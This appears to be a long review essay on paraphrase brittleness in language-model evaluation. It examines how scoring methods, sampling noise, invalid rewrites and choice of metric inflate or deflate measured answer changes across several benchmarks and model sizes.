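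That example also shows that some apparently ambiguous questions are clear enough for a careful reader, since companies don't have dates of birth. On average, the models chose the right reading 80.0% of the time when the property was the only clue, and 90.5% when the question also named the type, as in "company Apple". Nearly half of the wrong readings therefore remained after the type was added, and these are hard to attribute to ambiguity in the question.

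The strongest argument against the model is that it usually answers ambiguous questions without flagging the ambiguity, even when it can detect it. Su and Cardie tested ten models, and most correctly identified 60–80% of ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous. When asked to answer the questions, the models typically gave a direct answer more than 95% of the time, and no model responded to more than about 5% of the ambiguous ones with a request for clarification. Someone who reads only "2003" can't tell that the answer depends on a guess, and a colleague who words the question differently may get another date.

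Models can also be consistent when a question has more than one right answer. In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) gave models number sequences that several rules could have produced, then asked separately for the next number and for the rule. GPT-4's two answers agreed 82% of the time, compared with an expected 15% if it had chosen at random among the valid answers. Disagreement matters to users who need both answers, because a number and a rule can each be acceptable alone but contradict each other.

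However, Su and Cardie's results are weaker evidence that models recognize ambiguity than the high scores suggest, because most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. Their high scores on the ambiguous questions partly reflect a tendency to answer "ambiguous". GPT-4 instead tended to call questions clear, and it recognized only 15–27% of the ambiguous ones. If models asked for clarification whenever they labeled a question ambiguous, they would often interrupt people whose questions were clear.

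A model is at fault when it answers an ambiguous question without saying which reading it chose, but answer changes are a poor measure of this. A model that answers 2013 every time leaves its assumption unstated just as one that switches does, yet it would pass a paraphrase test. Changes between two defensible answers therefore should not count as brittleness. A better test would check whether the reply states its assumption, as in "The American series ended in 2013".

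## How many answer changes come from scoring or chance?

Even when a rewrite is valid and the question is clear, an answer change can come from a scoring error or chance rather than the wording. With the crudest scoring methods, errors in scoring can produce most of the changes in a test. Chance usually produces fewer, though in some tests it may account for more than half of the variation.

### How marking creates false changes

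Log-likelihood scoring takes the most probable option as the model's choice and ignores any written reply. This works well if the model was about to write one of the options, but otherwise the probabilities being compared have little to do with its answer.

Two of the prompt templates that Hua and colleagues used show how this can go wrong. One ends with "Final answer:", and the other asks for a reply of the form "The answer is [choice]." Suppose the correct option is B and the program compares the probabilities of the four letters (the numbers are invented).

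| Next piece of text | Template ending in "Final answer:" | Template asking for a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.004% |
| B | 80% | 0.003% |
| C | 5% | 0.001% |
| D | 3% | 0.001% |
| The | 1% | 99% |

With the first template, the program picks B and marks the model right. With the second, it picks A and marks the model wrong, although the model would have written "The answer is B" if the program had let it finish.

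Text matching can give different scores to replies that mean the same thing. For NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, Hua and colleagues' program scores a reply by the words it shares with the expected answer. If the expected answer is "50 years", the reply "50 years" scores 1 and "Fifty years" scores 0.5.

### What remains after better marking

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. They scored the replies first with the usual scoring programs, where these existed, and then with an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the question, the correct answer and the reply. They used log-likelihood scoring only for the four open models on the three multiple-choice benchmarks.

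The largest effect they describe is for Gemma-2, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. With log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. The standard deviation was 0.28, compared with 0.005 with the LLM judge. Guessing among four options would give 25% accuracy, so for at least one template the log-likelihood scores probably carried almost no information about the model's answers.

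Better marking also made the ranking of models more stable. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means the models rank in the same order under every template. The last column comes from a separate check in which three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, usual program | Rank correlation, LLM judge | Same result under all 12 templates (human marking) |
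|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% (Gemma-2) |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% (Gemma-2) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% (Gemma-2) |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% (GPT-4.1-mini) |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% (GPT-4.1-mini) |
| SimpleQA | none | 0.81 | 88% (GPT-4.1-mini) |

On MATH, the judge made no difference because the usual scoring program already recognized equivalent mathematical expressions. The problem is therefore bad scoring programs, and a good one can do as well as a judge.

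In the human marking by Hua and colleagues, 27% of questions across all six benchmarks had results that changed between templates. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, 48% did. Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts is largely an artifact of evaluation. That is a fair reading of the average accuracies, but their human marking doesn't support it for single questions.

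Average accuracy can stay steady across templates even when the results on many single questions change. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and the result on each of 140 of them is a coin toss under every template. The model will get about 70 of those 140 right each time, give or take 6, so its accuracy will have a standard deviation of about 0.006. That is close to the 0.005 measured for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, where the result changed on 14% of the human-marked questions.

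The same data give a rough estimate of how much measured inconsistency remains after human marking. If accuracy was 90% under one template and 25% under another, at least 65% of the questions must have changed result between them. The any-change rate after human marking was 14%, so at most about a fifth of the inconsistency remained. That 14% is only 7 questions out of 50, so the true share could be as high as two fifths. Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge is also an extreme case, since Qwen-2 did not look much less stable under log-likelihood scoring than under the judge.

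The share of questions with any change across 12 templates is also higher than the share that change between two templates. Agreement across templates in the students' marks was 0.81 by Fleiss' kappa, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa for more than two sets of marks. Two templates picked at random therefore gave different results on at most 9% of questions overall and at most 16% on GPQA-Diamond.

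Brittleness explains only part of these changes. The templates changed the instructions and the format, for example by numbering the options instead of lettering them, but not the question itself. For MATH, Hua and colleagues also changed the worked examples before each question, and some of the 12 templates differed only in those examples. On NarrativeQA, the students often disagreed with one another about which answers were right.

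### Several wordings for each option

Janeiro and colleagues wanted log-likelihood scoring to depend less on how the benchmark's author happened to word the options. Their rule of scoring each option by its most probable wording, which they call ParaEval, gives option *i* the score

ŝᵢ = maxⱼ log P(aᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ | q),

where q is the question and aᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is the *j*-th wording of the option.

ParaEval was tested on two small English models, one trained on the original text and the other on the same text after a language model had translated it into Spanish and back. With standard scoring, the first model scored 72.3% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and the second scored 70.0%. With ParaEval, the scores were 70.4% and 70.3%. If both models learned the same facts, nearly all of the original gap came from the wording of the options.

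Another of their results is weaker evidence. When they scored the correct option by the best of its six wordings and gave each wrong option only one, accuracy on ARC-Easy rose by about 8 points for the smallest model. They conclude that many of its errors came from how the correct option was worded. But an option with six chances at a high probability will win more often than an option with one, even if the model's probabilities are unrelated to which answer is correct. When only the wrong options got extra wordings, accuracy fell by about 12 points.

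ParaEval can't measure brittleness because it credits a model even if it recognizes the right answer in only one of six wordings. Janeiro and colleagues chose to take the maximum across wordings because they wanted to know whether the model has the knowledge in any form.

### Replies that leave the requested format

A rewrite can also change the form of a reply, so that the scoring program can no longer find the answer. *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse* (Liu and Meng, 2026) tested five small models on 150 prompts, each with five rewrites, at a temperature of zero. When the original prompt asked for only a label or a single choice, the models often answered the rewrites in conversational prose. Only about 22% of these conversational replies contained the correct label.

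According to Liu and Meng, the other 78% fell outside the set of permitted answers. The two shares add up to 100%, which leaves no separate share for replies that named a wrong label, so the 78% may include some ordinary errors. If a rewrite drops the request for a bare label, a reply in prose is reasonable.

Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) separated the answer from its format in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*. They asked eight small open models to sort 4,000 news items into four topics and to reply in JSON, a standard data format that programs can read. Each reply had to contain the topic and some words copied from the text. They wrote one base prompt and three rewrites with the same requirements.

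With the base prompt, 98.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's replies contained readable JSON. With the first rewrite, only 31.2% did, yet the model chose the same topic as before for 94.1% of the items. In one reply, it correctly chose "Sports" but left out the brackets around a list. A program that counts unreadable replies as wrong would report a change on about two thirds of the items, but the topic would have changed in fewer than a tenth of those. With the second rewrite, 97.9% of replies were readable, so the same program would have reported few changes caused by formatting.

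Broken JSON is still a fault, because the prompt clearly specified JSON and another program may depend on it. But it isn't evidence that the model's answer about the news item changed.

This problem varies widely by model and benchmark. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a pattern-matching program failed to find an answer in 5.2% of replies from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on ARC-Easy and 47.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test. For Gemma-3 27B, the failure rate was at most 3.6% on each of the six multiple-choice benchmarks.

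Longer instructions can have the same effect by making replies longer. In *The Calibration Floor* (2026), models reviewed their own answers, and one wording of the request invited them to work through each option again. More replies then hit the length limit before reaching an answer. This changed the effect of readable answers on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from a gain of 10.5 points to a loss of 1 point, while the effect of changes in content stayed small.

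### Repeating an identical prompt

To measure chance, a tester sends the same prompt several times and counts how often the answers differ. This is necessary even at a temperature of zero, because hardware rounds numbers as it adds them, so the total can depend on the order of the additions. If a machine keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum is rounded back to 100. But adding 0.4 and 0.4 first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. A model adds up millions of numbers for each word, and the order can vary between runs.

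Measured rates at temperature zero range from nothing to most of the cases:

- *FAER* (2026) found identical text across three runs on all 64 of its test problems.
- *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) ran an LLM judge again on identical input, and 3–7% of its labels changed.
- *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) asked four models to find the faulty lines in programs, 13 times per case. They gave at least two different sets of lines in 42–65% of cases on one benchmark and 71–87% on another.

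The last result is so high partly because a set of lines can differ in many ways and 13 runs give many chances for a difference. In *FAER*, chance had no visible effect, but the final answer differed between two prompts on 25% of the problems. One of those prompts added a formatting instruction with an example, so it was more than a rewording.

Chance matters more at temperatures above zero. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times. Llama 3 8B Instruct gave the same answer at least nine times on 79% of the questions at a temperature of 0.3, but on only 50% at 1.0. Its average accuracy at 0.3 had a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points over the ten runs, so again the average stayed steady while individual answers changed.

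An LLM judge can also make random scoring errors. If it marks nine replies to each question and gets a random 1% of replies wrong, about 9% of questions will show a change even if the model never changes its answer. Replacing a rigid scoring program with a judge removes one source of false changes but may introduce a smaller one.

### Subtracting the noise

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p in the original wording and p′ in the rewrite. Two runs of the original give different results with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the rewrite with probability 2p′(1 − p′). One run of each gives different results with probability p(1 − p′) + p′(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the two repeat rates from this last figure leaves exactly

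(p − p′)².

If rewording lowers the chance of a right answer from 90% to 60%, answers to the original and the rewrite disagree 42% of the time. Two answers to the same wording disagree 18% of the time for the original and 48% for the rewrite, an average of 33%. Subtracting that average from 42% leaves only 9 points, despite the 30-point drop in accuracy, so subtraction gives a cautious estimate of how much wording matters.

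The any-change rate needs a different baseline, with the same prompt repeated as many times as the test has wordings. A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time gives different results in 18% of pairs of runs, but in 61% of sets of nine. Faghih and colleagues relied on deterministic decoding, which always picks the most probable word, to rule out chance. If the model were right 90% of the time on 5% of their questions and its results never varied on the rest, nine identical prompts would produce an any-change rate of about 3%, a fifth of GPT-4.1's 15.05% on GSM8K. Running each prompt only twice would suggest a correction of less than 1 percentage point.

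Maiti and Chowdhury ran the base prompt three times at a temperature of 0.2, so changes due to chance can be subtracted from their results. They report the share of items that received the same topic in all three runs. When one run differs from the other two, two of the three pairs of runs disagree, so the disagreement rate per pair is two thirds of the share of items whose topic changed.

Their stability figure probably counts unreadable JSON as a change, since it is never higher than the share of items with readable JSON in all three runs. The comparison between prompts does not require readable JSON. The table therefore gives two estimates of the repeat rate, one from items with readable JSON in every run and one from all items. The table omits Olmo-3-7B, whose replies were mostly unreadable.

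| Model | Topic differs between base prompt and rewrite | Topic differs between repeats | Surviving share of topic changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 3 8B | 6.6% | 0.6–1.9% | 72–91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.1% | 0.5–1.5% | 70–91% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.2% | 1.0–3.2% | 61–87% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 6.1% | 0.5–2.8% | 54–92% |
| LFM2 8B | 6.6% | 1.3–3.5% | 46–80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 1.5–8.1% | 23–86% |
| Falcon3 7B | 4.6% | 1.7–4.1% | 11–63% |

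For most of these models, more than half of the topic changes probably come from the prompt. The ranges are wide because a test with few answer changes is sensitive to small errors in the baseline. It would have helped to run the rewrites repeatedly as well as the originals, since answers to a rewrite may vary more from run to run.

For numeric scores, chance variation should be subtracted using variances, which add up, unlike standard deviations. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that watch a robot and score its progress on an instruction. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 when the instruction was repeated and 0.52 when it was reworded. Squaring these gives variances of about 0.008 and 0.27, so chance accounts for only about 3% of the variation across rewordings.

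Product recommendations gave a very different result. In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) asked models with web search to recommend products, such as the best software for managing customers. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of shared brands divided by the number of distinct brands across the two lists. The overlap was 0.50 to 0.61 when they repeated the same prompt and 0.29 when they reworded it lightly, for example by replacing "best" with "top".

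The lists of brands differed by 0.39 to 0.50 when prompts were repeated without rewording, and by 0.71 when they were reworded. This suggests that chance accounts for roughly 55–70% of the difference between reworded prompts, although Jack and colleagues conclude that wording is the dominant influence on which brands appear. The repeats used a separate set of prompts, so some of the remaining difference may come from the choice of products.

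## Is the surviving share different for small and frontier models?

The surviving share is probably smaller for stronger models, although there seems to be no published hand audit of a model released in 2026. A strong model seldom changes its answer on a valid rewrite, but it should change its answer when a rewrite changes the meaning. Invalid rewrites should therefore cause a larger share of its answer changes. In the example of 2,000 rewrites, the false share was 12% for the less consistent model and 41% for the more consistent one.

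### Does the evidence fit the prediction?

In the GSM8K results from Faghih and colleagues, a smaller share of the measured inconsistency survived for the models with the lowest mismatch rates. Under the first filter, the five models with the lowest rates averaged 3.2%, and the five with the highest averaged 17%. Adding GPT-5 as a second judge cut the first group's average to 2.2%, so 69% of it survived, while the second group's average stayed at 17%. With GPT-5.4-mini as the second judge, 84% survived for the first group and 101% for the second, meaning its average rose slightly.

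Suspect rewrites added about one percentage point to the strong group's average and nothing measurable to the weak group's. One reason may be that scoring against an answer key misses false changes when a model gets both the original and the invalid rewrite wrong, as weak models often do. The weak group's rates are also noisy enough that a small drop could go undetected.

The hand audit by Cho and colleagues seems to be evidence against this, because the share of flagged cases that were real faults was similar for GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, although GPT-4 failed 14% of its tests and Hermes 2 failed 21%. If false positives had occurred in 7% of tests for every model, half of GPT-4's failures would have been real, compared with two thirds of Hermes 2's. The readers checked about 320 cases per model, enough to detect a gap that large.

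Both results can hold, because many of the false positives in that audit came from comparing the outputs, not from invalid rewrites. A more consistent model varies its phrasing less, so it produces fewer comparison errors as well as fewer real faults, and the ratio between the two can stay the same. Across ten repeated runs, at most 11% of the comparison errors appeared every time, compared with 46% of the false positives caused by a faulty change to the input. Cho and colleagues say this is because false positives from faulty input changes do not depend on the model.

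The audited tests also had no answer key, so a weak model's change from one wrong answer to another still counted as an inconsistency. On GSM8K, scoring against the answer key can miss such changes because both answers are wrong.

Sampling equal numbers of failures from each combination of task and relation may have narrowed the gap further. If GPT-4 did better mainly on a few combinations, most of the audited failures came from combinations where the three models failed about equally often.

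Finally, the three models were fairly close in accuracy. GPT-4 matched the datasets' labels on about 74% of the original texts, and the other two each matched them on about 64%. The range on GSM8K was wider, from 63% for the smallest Qwen-3 model to 95% for GPT-4.1-mini. The audit is therefore a weak test of the prediction, but it suggests that the prediction should cover only invalid rewrites. Scoring errors may become rarer as models improve.

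### Do larger models change their answers less often?

The prediction assumes that stronger models are more consistent on valid rewrites. Faghih and colleagues examined this with six models from the Qwen-3 family, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each model answered with and without long reasoning, in which it writes out its steps before answering. The table shows mismatch rates, first without long reasoning and then with it.

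| Parameters | GSM8K | MATH-500 | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 17.7% / 12.5% | 23.3% / 11.5% | 21.9% / 20.0% | 9.1% / 28.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 11.4% / 7.2% | 11.9% / 1.6% | 23.1% / 17.7% | 21.8% / 13.7% |
| 4 billion | 5.7% / 3.8% | 7.3% / 3.0% | 19.0% / 10.9% | 20.3% / 18.8% |
| 8 billion | 4.8% / 2.8% | 8.4% / 2.2% | 15.7% / 8.0% | 16.3% / 20.2% |
| 14 billion | 3.3% / 3.1% | 5.6% / 2.9% | 11.7% / 9.9% | 16.3% / 19.2% |
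| 32 billion | 4.1% / 3.1% | 6.2% / 2.1% | 13.7% / 9.5% | 15.0% / 20.5% |

Faghih and colleagues conclude that consistency improves with size and with reasoning. This is true on average, but most of the improvement is among the smaller models. Without reasoning, average inconsistency across the four benchmarks falls from 18% for the smallest model to 9% at 14 billion parameters, then rises slightly at 32 billion. With reasoning, it stays at about 8% to 9% from 4 billion parameters upwards.

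Some of the fall on GSM8K comes from higher accuracy alone. Among questions that a model got right in the original wording, the majority result was wrong for 16.0% with the smallest model and 3.2% with the largest. Among questions that a model first got wrong, the majority result was right for 20.6% with the smallest model and 19.6% with the largest, with no steady trend across the other four sizes. The largest model had far fewer questions in this second group.

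Stricter filtering makes the benefit of size look larger. The smallest model's GSM8K mismatch rate was 4.3 times the largest model's before the stricter filtering and 6.5 times with GPT-5 as a second judge. This is consistent with suspect rewrites inflating low rates the most in proportion.

SimpleQA does not follow the pattern because these models can answer almost none of its questions correctly. The smallest model got no original question right and did not attempt 90% of them, so its low mismatch rate reflects consistent non-answers. With long reasoning, it attempted most questions, nearly always wrongly, and its mismatch rate tripled. The largest model got about 4% right in either mode. Without reasoning, 68% of its replies were wrong and 28% were not attempts, while with reasoning 50% were wrong and 46% were not attempts. Most of its changes must therefore be between a wrong answer and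 no answer, and a more even split between the two allows more of these changes.

A model can also appear consistent by being wrong every time. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1-mini had about half the mismatch rate of GPT-4.1 (6.9% against 13.9%), but it got only 15.7% of the questions right, compared with 38.3% for GPT-4.1. It answered 80% wrongly, and because all wrong answers get the same mark, two different wrong answers to the same question count as consistent.

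Some of these figures are based on very few cases. For example, the largest model's 2.1% on MATH-500 with reasoning is three questions out of 141. The number of questions also differs with and without reasoning. On TruthfulQA, for instance, the largest model's figures cover 388 questions without reasoning and 275 with it.

The any-change rate would be a useful second measure, but the paper's figures for GSM8K conflict. When answers are marked only right or wrong, this rate should equal best-case accuracy minus worst-case accuracy. GPT-4.1's best-case accuracy is 96.5%, but its worst-case accuracy is 70.0% in one table and 87.2% in another. Those figures imply an any-change rate of 26.5% or 9.3%, but the paper reports 15.05%, so any conclusion that relies on that figure needs caution.

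### How Brittlebench separates difficulty from wording

Romanou and colleagues tested stronger models. The October 2026 version of their study covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and six open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They examined how much of the variation in a model's results comes from differences in question difficulty and how much comes from changes to the prompt.

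Let Y be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, D the question, and P the version of the prompt. The total variance then splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)].

The first part is the variance between questions in the share of versions answered correctly. The second is the average variance within a question. Romanou and colleagues define the brittleness score as the second part divided by the total.

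In the invented test with five questions and five wordings, the model got 100%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 20% of the wordings right on questions A to E. The variance of those five shares is 0.08. Within a question whose share is p, the variance is p(1 − p), which averages 0.16 over the five questions. The total variance is 0.24, so the brittleness score is 0.16/0.24, or 67%.

Each model answered each version only once, so the second part is an upper limit on the effect of the prompt. It includes variation between runs of an identical prompt, which the formula would put in a third part if there were repeated runs. A model with a 50% chance of being right on every question, whatever the wording, would get a brittleness score close to 100%. Romanou and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 at a temperature of zero and assume that the remaining randomness is negligible, but they can't measure it. Invalid rewrites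 would also raise the second part, but it leaves out any change from one wrong answer to another.

The score was about half for most of the open models, large and small, and somewhat over a quarter for the two commercial ones. However, it doesn't measure how often results change. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of being right on every version of every question. Two versions of a question give different results only 2% of the time, but all the variance is within questions, so the score is 100%. Suppose another model is always right on 50% of questions, always wrong on 40%, and right half the time on the other 10%. Two versions then give different results 5% of the time, but the score is 10%.

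The commercial models also had less total variance, so the part due to prompts was smaller in absolute terms too. This is evidence that more capable models are less sensitive to prompt changes. But the score combines paraphrases with typos, stray punctuation and other changes, so it can't isolate how much of the benefit applies to paraphrases.

### Accuracy lost under paraphrase

Brittlebench also reports accuracy separately for each kind of change. Each question had three paraphrases: one with different vocabulary, one with a different sentence structure, and one with no set rule. The table shows the drop in accuracy for the worst version in each group when the prompt has no worked examples. The intervals come from resampling the six benchmarks.

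| Model | Original accuracy | Paraphrase (95% interval) | Typos and other word damage | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 0.38 points (0.00–1.49) | 6.49 | 1.87 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 5.66 points (0.69–12.35) | 9.32 | 0.77 |
| Qwen-32B | 81.5% | 0.49 points (0.17–1.18) | 7.54 | 5.41 |
| Qwen-8B | 78.5% | 0.60 points (0.06–1.27) | 8.50 | 16.47 |
| Qwen-4B | 75.7% | 1.18 points (no interval given) | 9.27 | 7.17 |
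| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 0.88 points (0.18–1.95) | 7.49 | 6.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | none (accuracy rose) | 7.08 | 10.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | none (accuracy rose) | 9.42 | 21.61 |

Larger Qwen models lose less accuracy on paraphrased questions than smaller ones, but the differences are well under one point. Paraphrasing raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 1.8 to 3.2 points. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model's paraphrases may be easier to answer because they use more standard language. For Llama 3.1 70B, paraphrasing raised accuracy by about 2 points without worked examples but lowered it by 3 to 4 points with them.

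GPT-5's 5.66-point drop probably overstates the effect of rewording. GPT-5 also lost about 4 points when the testers added a persona or an emotional phrase to the prompt, so the three paraphrases lowered its accuracy by only about 0.5 to 1.7 points more than those additions did. GPT-5 was run with minimal reasoning, and its original accuracy was below Qwen-8B's, which suggests that this setting is a poor guide to its full ability. The interval is also too wide to show that frontier models are more sensitive to rewording than small ones.

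None of these drops in accuracy measures how often answers changed, because gains and losses cancel. Claude Opus 4.5 got 78.64% of the original questions right and 78.26% of the worst paraphrases. It could have switched between right and wrong on as few as 0.38% of questions, or on as many as 43% if every wrong answer became right and slightly more right answers became wrong. The true figure is surely far below 43%, but we can't calculate it from accuracy alone.

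In two other comparisons, the mismatch rate was larger than the difference in accuracy. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 with 1.7 billion parameters scored 16.9% both on the original wordings and by majority vote, but its mismatch rate was 23.1%. Romanou and colleagues also compared Claude Opus 4.5 with and without step-by-step reasoning on 83,870 questions. Accuracy differed by 2.3 points, but the result differed on 5.8% of the questions.

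Typos and padding need separate treatment because neither gives the model a clear question in different words, as a valid paraphrase does. The typo setting gave each word a 50% chance of being misspelled, so the model had to work out the intended words. Padding added five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks to each end of the prompt and left the question's wording unchanged.

Combining these with paraphrases also changes the comparison between models. Averaged over all the groups, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.58 points, nearly seven times its loss under paraphrase. Padding hurt small open models badly and the commercial models very little, so capability appears to protect models more in a combined figure than in the paraphrase results alone. Reasoning only slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss across typos, deleted function words and extra spaces, from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

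### When larger models lose more

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, found no consistent benefit from model size. They tested 23 models with about 0.3 to 235 billion parameters on the benchmarks MMLU, SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage) and AMEGA (open questions about patients, scored against clinical guidelines). One set of rewrites replaced words with synonyms, and another changed sentence structure, for example from active to passive.

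Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU by an average of 7.7 points, while rearranging the sentences lowered it by only 1.6 points. With synonyms, larger models tended to lose more accuracy on MMLU (the correlation between size and loss was 0.84) but less on SQuAD (−0.47) and AMEGA (−0.67).

The MMLU result partly reflects how little accuracy the smallest models could lose. A model that guesses scores about 25% on any wording, so a fairer measure is the loss as a share of the accuracy above 25%. The table shows this share for three model families, calculated from the published scores.

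| Model | MMLU accuracy | Loss with synonyms | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8% | 2.7 points | 20% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2% | 5.7 points | 18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2% | 8.7 points | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5% | 9.5 points | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0% | 7.0 points | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 8.1 points | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4% | 9.3 points | 17% |
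| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 9.7 points | 24% |
| Qwen3 30B | 77.2% | 8.4 points | 16% |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5% | 9.4 points | 16% |

Measured this way, the loss is about the same across Gemma sizes and somewhat smaller for the larger Llama and Qwen models. After the correction, larger models no longer look more fragile on MMLU, but they also don't show the large benefit of size seen in the GSM8K mismatch rates.

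Invalid rewrites could explain why every model lost a similar share. The researchers told the rewriting model to keep technical terms, but it failed to do so in their own example. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, it changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", and "Goal-setting" to "Objective-establishing". This removed the name by which someone would recognize Maslow's theory. If synonyms had damaged about a fifth of the questions like this, every model would lose about a fifth of its correct answers, and the models with the highest original scores would lose the most points.

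Kostić and colleagues instead conclude that models rely more on particular words than on sentence structure. If models of every size were equally brittle, the results would show the same flat pattern that invalid rewrites would produce, and they report no human check of the rewrites that could separate the two explanations. Invalid rewrites may be the better explanation, because the larger models did better on SQuAD, where the rewriting model had to leave the answer in the passage unchanged. This is only weak evidence, since the benchmarks differ in many other ways.

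### The lack of audits on current models

The surviving share for models released in 2026 is inferred from older models. *From Untestable to Testable*, published in March 2026, still relies on the audit of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, and calls this kind of language model testing "surprisingly understudied". Cho and colleagues leave newer models, such as OpenAI's o3, to future work. In Brittlebench, people checked the quality of the rewrites, but nobody read the cases in which Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 changed its answer.

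The trend may not continue, because the models that write the paraphrases are improving too. Suppose a newer model changes its answer on 0.5% of valid rewrites and 60% of invalid ones. If 5% of the rewrites are invalid, 14% of its answer changes survive once those rewrites are removed. If a better writing model reduces the invalid share to 1%, 45% survive. The quality of the rewrites would therefore affect the surviving share more than any further gain in consistency.

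Auditing a strong model would take little time. GPT-4.1's mismatches on GSM8K came from only 30 questions with about 250 rewrites in total, which two people could read independently in a day or two.

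## What else makes headline figures too high or too low?

The choice of measure can change a headline figure far more than removing invalid rewrites does. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, stricter filtering with GPT-5 cut the mismatch rate by about a third. Choosing a different measure from the same study can make the figure seven times smaller or five times larger. The number of rewrites, their source and the selection of questions also affect it.

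### Five figures for the same answers

All the figures in this table come from Faghih and colleagues and describe GPT-4.1's answers to the same 970 GSM8K questions.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy change when the majority result replaces the original result | −0.41 points |
| Mismatch rate | 3.09% |
| Accuracy change when the average over all wordings replaces the original result | −4.3 points |
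| Chance that two random wordings give different results | about 8% |
| Any-change rate | 15.05% |

The smallest figure is so low because gains and losses cancel. Based on the published rates, the majority result was wrong on 17 questions that GPT-4.1 had first answered correctly, and right on 13 that it had first got wrong. Those 30 mismatches produce a net loss of only four questions. Average accuracy falls further because it also counts failures on individual wordings of questions where the model answers most wordings correctly.

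The study reports an any-change rate of 15.05%, but one of its tables implies 26.5%, which fits its other measures better. If results changed on only 15.05% of questions, nearly all of those questions would have to split evenly between right and wrong for two random wordings to differ 8% of the time. The majority result would then cover about 92.5% of wordings on average, but the paper reports 94.7%.

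Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA is a more extreme case, with a mismatch rate of 23.12% and no change in accuracy. Faghih and colleagues attribute such gaps to offsetting errors, but these account for only about half of the mismatches here. Of the 89 mismatched questions, 22 went from right to wrong and 22 from wrong to right. On the other 45, the model switched between a wrong answer and no answer. If answers were marked only as right or not right, the mismatch rate would be about 11%.

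Mizrahi and colleagues also found that the choice of measure affected model rankings much more than removing invalid rewrites did. Discarding 10% of the rewritten instructions for one benchmark and about 16% for another as invalid left the rankings almost unchanged. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B ranked first by their best instruction, with 74% accuracy, but averaged only 17% and 15% across all instructions. Removing invalid rewrites could still have lowered every model's inconsistency rate without changing the rankings.

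### Why more rewrites give a higher rate

The any-change rate can only rise as the tester adds rewrites. Suppose 10% of questions are fragile, each rewrite of a fragile question changes the result 20% of the time, and the other questions never change. The any-change rate is then 2% with one rewrite, 6.7% with five, 8.3% with eight and 9.9% with twenty. The model is the same in every case, so any-change rates from different studies are comparable only if the studies used similar numbers of rewrites. Yu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by reporting failures both for one rewrite and for any of five.

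The gap between best-case and worst-case accuracy grows in the same way. Qwen-3 4B answered 35.7% of the original TruthfulQA questions correctly, 63.0% in at least one wording and 16.9% in every wording. A model can raise its best-case score by guessing among a few plausible answers. If it is equally likely to give either of two answers, one of them correct, nine wordings will produce the correct one at least once 99.8% of the time. Faghih and colleagues treat the best case as a sign of hidden knowledge because a random guess at an open question is unlikely to be right, but that reasoning doesn't apply when the model is choosing between so few answers.

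### Tests built from unstable questions

*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) is a benchmark built from questions that one model already answered inconsistently. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each rewrote every multiple-choice question once. The judge model, Llama-3.1-8B, then answered the original and both rewrites with the options in eight different orders. Choi kept a question only if the judge answered exactly one or two of its three wordings correctly in all eight orders.

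| Source | Questions before selection | Questions kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3,899 | 707 | 18% |
| ARC | 2,174 | 344 | 16% |
| CommonsenseQA | 6,995 | 2,083 | 30% |
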